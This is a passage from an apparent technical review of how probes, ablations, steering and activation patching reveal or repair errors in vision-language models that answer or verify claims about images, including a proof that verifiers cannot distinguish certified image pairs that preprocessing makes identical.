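|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among 10 samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The high values for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL are encouraging, but they combine wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers, so a bias towards one answer may explain part of them. They are also probably based on few errors. Qwen2-VL answered 87.4% of the questions correctly, so a test set of 200 questions, a fifth of the benchmark, would contain only about 25 errors.

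On VQAv2, a set of general questions about images, PaliGemma's confidence predicted its errors better than the probe did (0.892 against 0.795). *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) tested VLMs on tasks that require combining several items. Its probes identified the items that belong to the correct solution more accurately than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly.

Mann and colleagues also switched off neurons (individual entries of the hidden state) that their probes relied on. In LLaVA, switching off five of these neurons lowered accuracy on 200 questions from 54.5% to 52.5%, or four fewer correct answers. Switching off five random neurons had no effect. They conclude that LLaVA concentrates information about reliability in a few neurons, while the other two models spread it widely.

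The evidence for this contrast is weak. PaliGemma lost only one point when 1,000 of the 2,048 neurons in a layer were switched off, which does suggest robustness. Qwen2-VL lost nothing with 2,000 of its 3,584 switched off, but it started at 55% accuracy. If these were yes/no questions, it was nearly guessing and had little accuracy to lose. The LLaVA result also conflicts with a figure caption in the same study, which gives an average accuracy drop of 30.1% for single neurons, while the text reports at most half a point.

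Even if the contrast is real, the experiments do not show what causes errors. Switching off the neurons made LLaVA less accurate, so these neurons help produce correct answers. To show that a neuron causes errors, one would have to change it and find that wrong answers become right.

### Warning, choosing and repairing

An error signal can be used to flag a likely mistake, choose among answers, or guide a repair. A signal that works for one use may not work for another, so each use needs its own evidence.

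A signal can warn of errors without causing them, as long as it predicts them in new cases. It must also add information to signals that are easier to compute, such as the verifier's confidence, and give few enough false alarms to be useful at realistic error rates. *CLOSE* (2026) tested a hidden-state score on VLMs that describe images. The score flagged 68–82% of the invented objects that the models confirmed when asked, but also 17–29% of the real ones. If only a tenth of the confirmed objects were invented, most warnings would be false.

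To choose among answers, a signal must rank right answers above wrong ones for the same question, so an AUROC computed across different questions is not enough to show that it can. The signal should be compared with a majority vote over the same number of samples, because voting needs no access to activations. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe chose among 32 answers from a text-only model. It was right on 77.8% of questions in the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, compared with 77.1% for majority voting. On NQ-open, it was right on 45.8%, compared with 49.2% for majority voting. Picking a correct answer whenever the samples included one would have reached 87.9% on TriviaQA and 69.5% on NQ-open.

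To repair a verifier, an intervention must correct wrong verdicts and leave most correct ones unchanged. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) recommends also checking what the changed decisions become. It steered text-only models that use tools, and many wrong decisions changed into other wrong decisions. If a verifier can only accept or reject, changing a false acceptance always produces a correct rejection, so the main risk is making correct verdicts wrong. If a verifier names the first wrong step, the intervention could also replace one misidentified step with another.

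If a verifier has only two possible verdicts, its errors can also be corrected without changing its activations. Reversing every flagged verdict reduces the number of errors if more than half of the warnings are right. For example, the rule based on Villuri and colleagues' probe would flag 52 of Qwen3-4B's 82 errors and about 30 correct verdicts. Reversing all of these would leave about 60 errors, even if the probe's direction had no influence on the verifier.

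## Visual errors and where the evidence is lost

Whether a verifier's activations can reveal or repair a visual error depends on how far the relevant detail of the image got. Suppose again that the chart verifier accepts the claim "the third bar is the tallest" although the fourth bar is slightly taller. The model may have lost the difference between the bars in one of three ways:

- The evidence never reaches the language model. Resizing makes the two bars equally tall, so the visual tokens are the same whichever bar was taller in the original chart.
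- The evidence arrives in a form that the model cannot use. The visual tokens differ slightly depending on which bar is taller, but the later layers fail to extract the difference.
- The evidence is usable, but the verdict does not depend on it. The hidden states represent the fourth bar as taller, and the verifier accepts the claim anyway, perhaps because it accepts most claims.

All three causes produce the same false acceptance, so a missed perception error could come from any of them. But if a judge shows informativeness bias on a question it answers correctly when asked directly, that suggests it has the evidence and doesn't use it.

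### What a probe can show

The cases differ in what a probe for the visual fact (here, which bar is taller) should find on matched images:

| Case | Probe for the visual fact | What might correct the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence never arrives | No probe beats guessing at any layer of the language model | New image data, such as an enlarged crop |
| Evidence arrives in a poor form | A simple probe fails, a more complex one may succeed | A better vision encoder or further training |
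| Evidence is usable but unused | A simple probe succeeds even where the verdict is wrong | A change in how later layers use the visual tokens |

There is no sharp boundary between poorly encoded and unused evidence. A model's later layers compute a non-linear function, so evidence that only a non-linear probe can read may be usable by some models but not others.

Evidence may be present even when a probe fails to detect it. The probe may be too simple, have too little training data, take the wrong form, or read the wrong layer or token. If one of 576 visual tokens holds the difference between the bars and the probe reads the average of all 576, the signal shrinks by a factor of 576. When El-Shangiti and colleagues used a probe that predicted the number of objects in an image as a single value on a scale, it was unreliable, especially in late layers. A linear probe with separate weights for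 each possible count worked well on the same hidden states.

Of the six studies that bear most directly on these cases, five tested VLMs that answer questions. Only one, on image preprocessing, concerns verifiers.

### Wrong answers despite visible evidence

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) estimates how often VLMs answer wrongly even though their activations contain the evidence for the right answer. LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered multiple-choice questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. The photographs came from a dataset that records each object's location and attributes.

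The VELens probe uses the visual tokens inside the marked region. At each layer, it multiplies a token's hidden state by the matrix that the model normally uses to score the next word, which ranks the whole vocabulary. If the car is yellow, the token's score is the share of competing colour words that rank below "yellow". VELens averages these scores over the region, and a logistic regression combines the averages from all layers to decide whether evidence for "yellow" is present. A second probe tests for evidence of the object itself. Its most accurate version measures the attention from the object's name in the question to the object's region. Together, the two probes reached an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

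Among wrong answers, the probes found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. These shares could be too high, because a probe can report evidence that is not there. Veikherman and colleagues therefore added noise to the object in each image and ran the probes again on the same errors. They assume that when the evidence is truly missing, the probes report it missing at least as often as they do on the noisy images. This gives a lower bound:

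share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − P(reported missing, original image) / P(reported missing, noisy image).

For every 1,000 errors by LLaVA, the probes flag missing evidence in 156. The published bound implies that they flag it in about 69% of the noisy images. If the evidence was truly missing in N of the errors, the probes flagged at least 0.69N of them, so 0.69N is at most 156 and N is at most about 225. The remaining errors, at least 775, involve unused evidence, which gives the published lower bound of 77.5%. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%. A similar upper bound uses images with a blurred background, but blurring raised the detection rate for LLaVA by only 2.3 points, so this bound rules out little.

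The assumption behind the lower bound may not hold. Noise hides both the object's identity and its colour, but in a natural error the object may be clear while its colour is not. The probes could then predict "yellow" from the presence of a banana. They would report missing evidence less often than on noisy images, and the true share of errors with unused evidence could fall below the bound. For LLaVA, unused evidence would still account for most errors unless the probes wrongly reported evidence in more than two thirds of the cases where it was missing. For Qwen, a rate of 40% would overturn the conclusion, so the result is considerably firmer for LLaVA.

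Some apparent errors may also come from the labels. Veikherman and colleagues merged detailed descriptions into broader ones to keep the list of answers short. An octagonal object counts as "triangular" and a cylindrical one as "curved", so a model can be marked wrong for an answer many people would accept.

To test whether models could make better use of the evidence, they also multiplied the attention that text tokens pay to the object's region by about 7.4 in every layer, before rescaling. This corrected 25.2% of the errors for which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, since extra attention should help more when the evidence is there. But about three quarters of the errors with apparent evidence remained, 4.7% of the answers that had been right became wrong, and the method requires knowing where the object is.

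Veikherman and colleagues expect VELens to extend to claims such as "the car is yellow", which require the same evidence as the question about its colour, but they did not test this. Comparisons between objects, such as the heights of two bars, would need a different probe because the evidence lies in the relation between two regions.

### Counts that the answer does not follow

Counting also involves a relation between several objects. El-Shangiti and colleagues generated four sets of images with one to nine simple shapes and added CountBench, a benchmark of real images. Their probes for the true count peaked in earlier layers than their probes for the model's answer. This fits the idea that the correct count is available before the model determines its answer.

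El-Shangiti and colleagues compared the two probes using SVCCA, which takes the main directions from each probe's weights and measures how well the two sets align. The score is 1 if the sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. With a single direction per probe, it equals the absolute value of the cosine between the two directions. The non-linear probes were nearly perpendicular, and the linear ones were only partly aligned. The researchers conclude that the model holds information about the true count along directions that are only weakly connected to its answer.

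However, probes with different weights can still rely on the same information. Two probes can produce similar readings from directions that are far apart, as in the text-only verifier, where the validity and verdict directions are 79° apart. Random starting weights are also nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and training may leave much of that randomness in a large probe. A useful baseline would be the alignment of two probes trained on the same labels from different starting weights.

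El-Shangiti and colleagues also developed a correction method. When an error probe flags an answer, the model receives its previous count with the message "That's definitely wrong" and counts again. This raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on average and by up to 15.6. The table shows the percentage of correct counts for this method, for asking again about every image, and for asking again about the same number of images chosen at random.

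| Model and images | No correction | Every image | Random images | Flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B, one colour and one shape | 23.7 | 30.5 | 28.8 | 35.1 |
| InternVL2-4B, mixed colours and shapes | 34.6 | 50.9 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one colour, mixed shapes | 67.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 77.5 |
| InternVL2-1B, CountBench | 40.2 | 49.2 | 46.8 | 47.0 |

Little of the largest gain, for InternVL2-4B, came from the probe, because asking again about every image did slightly better. The two methods were within about a point of each other in all but one case across the three larger models and all five datasets. The probe still saved computation, and it clearly improved InternVL2-1B's results on generated images.

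Even there, the improvement is weak evidence that the model recovered a count it had already encoded. On the generated images, InternVL2-1B corrected only 8–17% of the errors that the probe had correctly flagged. Picking one of the other eight counts at random would correct 12.5%. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25–61%, which random guessing cannot explain.

El-Shangiti and colleagues warn that their error probes on the vision encoder, which also predicted miscounts well, were probably detecting crowded scenes, where the models make more errors. Unless the comparison is limited to images with the same true count, the same objection could apply to their error probes on the language model, because its hidden states also encode the number of objects.

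### Recognising an object and recalling a fact

A model can also get a visual question wrong because it lacks a fact that is not in the image. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors from errors of perception with a series of tests on four VLMs. The models answered questions, such as where an insect is native to, and did not verify answers. Vo and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from a blank image, which left 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plants and animals.

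For each question, the model first had to say whether the image showed the correct object, and then whether it showed each of three incorrect ones. It passed if it said yes to the correct object and no to the others. If it passed but answered the original question wrongly, it was asked again with the object's name in the question. A correct answer this time means that the model had the fact but did not retrieve it from the image, while a wrong answer suggests that it did not have the fact.

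The recognition test is itself a small verification task, so a tendency to accept would distort it. A model that recognises a moth but accepts a wrong name as well as the right one receives the label "unknown entity". Some of these cases may therefore be false acceptances by a model that encodes the image well. The label also covers objects that the model encodes well but has never learned to name. Vo and colleagues state that their labels describe test outcomes and do not establish causes.

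They then trained probes on hidden states from before the answer. The hidden state at the last image token best predicted the outcome of recognition tests, while the hidden states at the last prompt tokens better predicted whether the answer would be right. The probes only weakly predicted whether naming the object would correct a wrong answer. An error probe for a verifier may likewise need hidden states from different tokens for different kinds of error.

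One of the probes could separate its two groups of training images by detecting image damage, without any information about what the model failed to recognise. Vo and colleagues made the first group, images with too little visual evidence, by degrading clear images with blur, noise, compression or lower resolution until the model no longer recognised the object. The second group contained undegraded images of objects that the model had never recognised.

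In a first trial, Vo and colleagues used the probes to choose a remedy for each question, such as repairing the image, naming the object or supplying facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. Some of these remedies give the model information it lacked, so the gain does not show that its activations already contained that information.

### False alarms on construction sites

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, combined probes with interventions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B labeled scenes with a worker and an excavator as "HAZARD" or "SAFE". This task resembles verifying the claim that the worker is in danger, although the models did not check proposed answers. Each of the 355 image pairs showed the same worker and excavator, close together in one image and far apart in the other.

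The models raised false alarms for most of the distant workers: 74% for Qwen and 100% for InternVL. Three explanations are possible. The models may not recognise the worker or the machine, they may not encode the distance, or they may encode the distance but decide mainly on the basis that a worker and an excavator appear together. To separate the last two, Zhou writes the score for "HAZARD" over "SAFE" as

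S = b + Δr + ε,

where r is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a distant one, and ε is variation between scenes. The offset b is the average score when the worker is far away, and Δ is the average change when the worker moves close. The answer is "HAZARD" if S is above 0. If b is 3 and Δ is 1, the average score rises from 3 to 4 as the worker approaches. The distance affects the score in the right direction, yet the model raises an alarm in both cases.

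The results fit this account. A probe distinguished near from far workers with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. Qwen gave the near scene a higher hazard score in 79% of pairs, and InternVL did so in 73%. A worker's presence influenced the score 2.4 times as much as distance did for Qwen, and 3.2 times as much for InternVL. When Zhou removed the worker from the images, Qwen's alarm rate fell to 11%.

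The near/far probe may partly detect the worker's position in the image, because moving the worker changes both position and distance. This would not explain why the models' own hazard scores change with distance, although position could affect those scores too.

Interventions on attention heads, on neurons and along steering directions did not eliminate the false alarms, perhaps because the effect depends on many components at once. Making the decision depend on the model's own representation of the distance worked better. At equal sensitivity to real hazards, it raised the share of distant workers that Qwen judged safe from 36% to 58%, though the other 42% still triggered an alarm. A new threshold for "HAZARD" achieved less, because it can compensate for a large b but cannot strengthen a weak Δ.

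### Which tokens to change

An intervention can also fail because it changes the wrong tokens. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) asked ten VLMs about objects with unusual properties, such as the colour of a blue banana. These models also answered questions rather than verifying answers. In seven of them, linear probes detected the altered property after only 10% of the layers, with an AUROC of at least 0.865. The probes were about as confident when the model then answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the colour but that prior knowledge sometimes overrides it. They acknowledge that probes for specific attributes would be a better test, because their measures of encoding might also respond to other features of the altered images.

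They then used activation patching on nine of the models, with 100 images each. They ran a model on an image of an ordinary yellow banana, copied hidden states from a middle layer and inserted them into the run on the blue banana. The table shows how often the answer changed from the colour in the image to the usual one.

| Hidden states replaced | Answers changed, range over nine models |
|---|---|
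| Last token only | 0–1% |
| All text tokens | 0–2% |
| All image tokens | 51–84% |
| All tokens | 60–84% |

Replacing every hidden state at a layer leaves the later layers with nothing from the blue banana, so they perform the same calculation as in the run on the yellow banana and produce the same first word. This would happen at any layer, so the last row is not evidence for Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that the chosen layer causes the model to follow the image. No answer changed from the usual colour to the altered one, which also follows from inserting only states from the ordinary image.

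Even when every text token holds a state from the yellow-banana run, the models still answer "blue", because later layers can read the colour from the image tokens again. At these layers, intervening on the last token alone will almost certainly not change the answer.

Interventions on the last token can work in VLMs if the layer and the direction are suitable. In the final layer, the last token's hidden state alone determines the next word, so replacing it there must change the answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues steered only the last prompt token and raised InternVL2-1B's accuracy on one set of images from about 27% to nearly 46%.

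Methods developed for text-only verifiers often change a single token, such as a paragraph break, and need adapting for multimodal verifiers. If steering the last token has no effect, researchers should try other layers and the image tokens before concluding that the direction is irrelevant. The right place to intervene also depends on the error. Changing the image tokens can correct a misread bar height, but when the image tokens come before the claim, researchers have to look for strictness or a preference for the first answer at later tokens.

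Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also steered three of the models at every token, along the difference between average hidden states for altered and ordinary images. At the best settings, this method and a variant based on a sparse autoencoder raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points, or 4 to 11 more correct answers out of 293. Steering worked best in early layers. For InternVL2, it raised accuracy by 3.4 points at layer 3 but only 0.3 at the layer where the visual answer first overtakes the usual one, so the layer where a decision becomes visible is not necessarily the best one to change. All of these test images had altered colours, so a vector that merely discouraged the usual colour would also raise accuracy here, but it would cause errors on images of ordinary bananas.

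### Images that no verifier can tell apart

Suppose software shrinks an image by replacing each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average. Pixels with a brightness of 100 and 140 become one pixel with a brightness of 120, as does any other pair with the same average, such as 120 and 120. Different originals can therefore produce the same smaller image. If one original contains a thin line that the other lacks, the claim "there is a line in the box" is true of only one of them, but the verifier receives the same data for both.

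In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) study verifiers directly. They construct pairs of images for the preprocessing software of real VLMs, where the same reasoning step is right for one image and wrong for the other. A pair is certified if comparing digital fingerprints confirms that everything the language model receives is bit-for-bit identical for both images.

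Real resizing software uses weighted averages of overlapping groups of pixels, but the principle is the same. The weights in the software they examined are whole numbers, so the resize (before final rounding) is a matrix K with integer entries. A change v to the pixels disappears if

Kv = 0.

Shrinking an image produces fewer pixels than it receives, so this system has fewer equations than unknowns and always has a nonzero solution. Multiplying by a common denominator turns any fractions into whole numbers. The solution may still be unusable, because pixel values only run from 0 to 255 and some required changes may be larger. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried rounding fractional solutions instead, but none of the 72 rounded patterns produced a certified pair, because about 1% of the output values still differed.

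Their main theorem says that every verifier has a balanced accuracy of exactly one half on a certified pair. The proof is short. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts the step. The verifier receives the same input for both images, so p is the same for both. It is right with probability p on the image where the step is correct and with probability 1 − p on the other, and the average is

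½ [p + (1 − p)] = ½.

Longer reasoning, majority votes and instructions to look again do not help, because they all use the same data. The theorem applies only if the verifier has no other access to the image, such as a separate high-resolution copy. If 20% of the pairs in a test are certified, no such verifier can exceed 90% balanced accuracy on it.

High similarity between two images' visual tokens does not prove that the evidence is missing. If preprocessing is deterministic and its outputs for the two images differ in even one value, some verifier could in principle use that value to tell them apart perfectly.

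Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 20 preprocessing configurations. Their method could produce image pairs for 17 of them, and they proved it could not for the other 3. They built certified pairs for three model architectures and certified four further preprocessors. In all 18 pairs they ran through a model, the scores behind the verdict were exactly equal for the two images. The scores differed in all 18 control pairs.

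The language model computes its hidden states from the same data for both members of a certified pair, so no probe on those states, linear or not, can tell the members apart. A deterministic verifier errs on exactly one member of each pair, but an error probe must give both the same score. Steering changes both verdicts together, so it can replace a false acceptance on one image with a false rejection on the other, but it cannot correct both. That requires new image data, such as an enlarged crop that passes through the preprocessing differently.

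Because the pairs are constructed, they do not show how common such errors are in natural images. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a natural error is of this kind. If a verifier corrects its verdict after receiving an enlarged crop, the original visual tokens may have lacked the detail, or they may have contained it in a form too weak for the model to use. On ordinary benchmark problems, Cakiroglu and colleagues found that sometimes a crop helped, sometimes more reasoning or a second look helped, and sometimes it was best to keep the first verdict. None of the methods they tested for choosing among these options from the preprocessed image did better than always keeping the first verdict.
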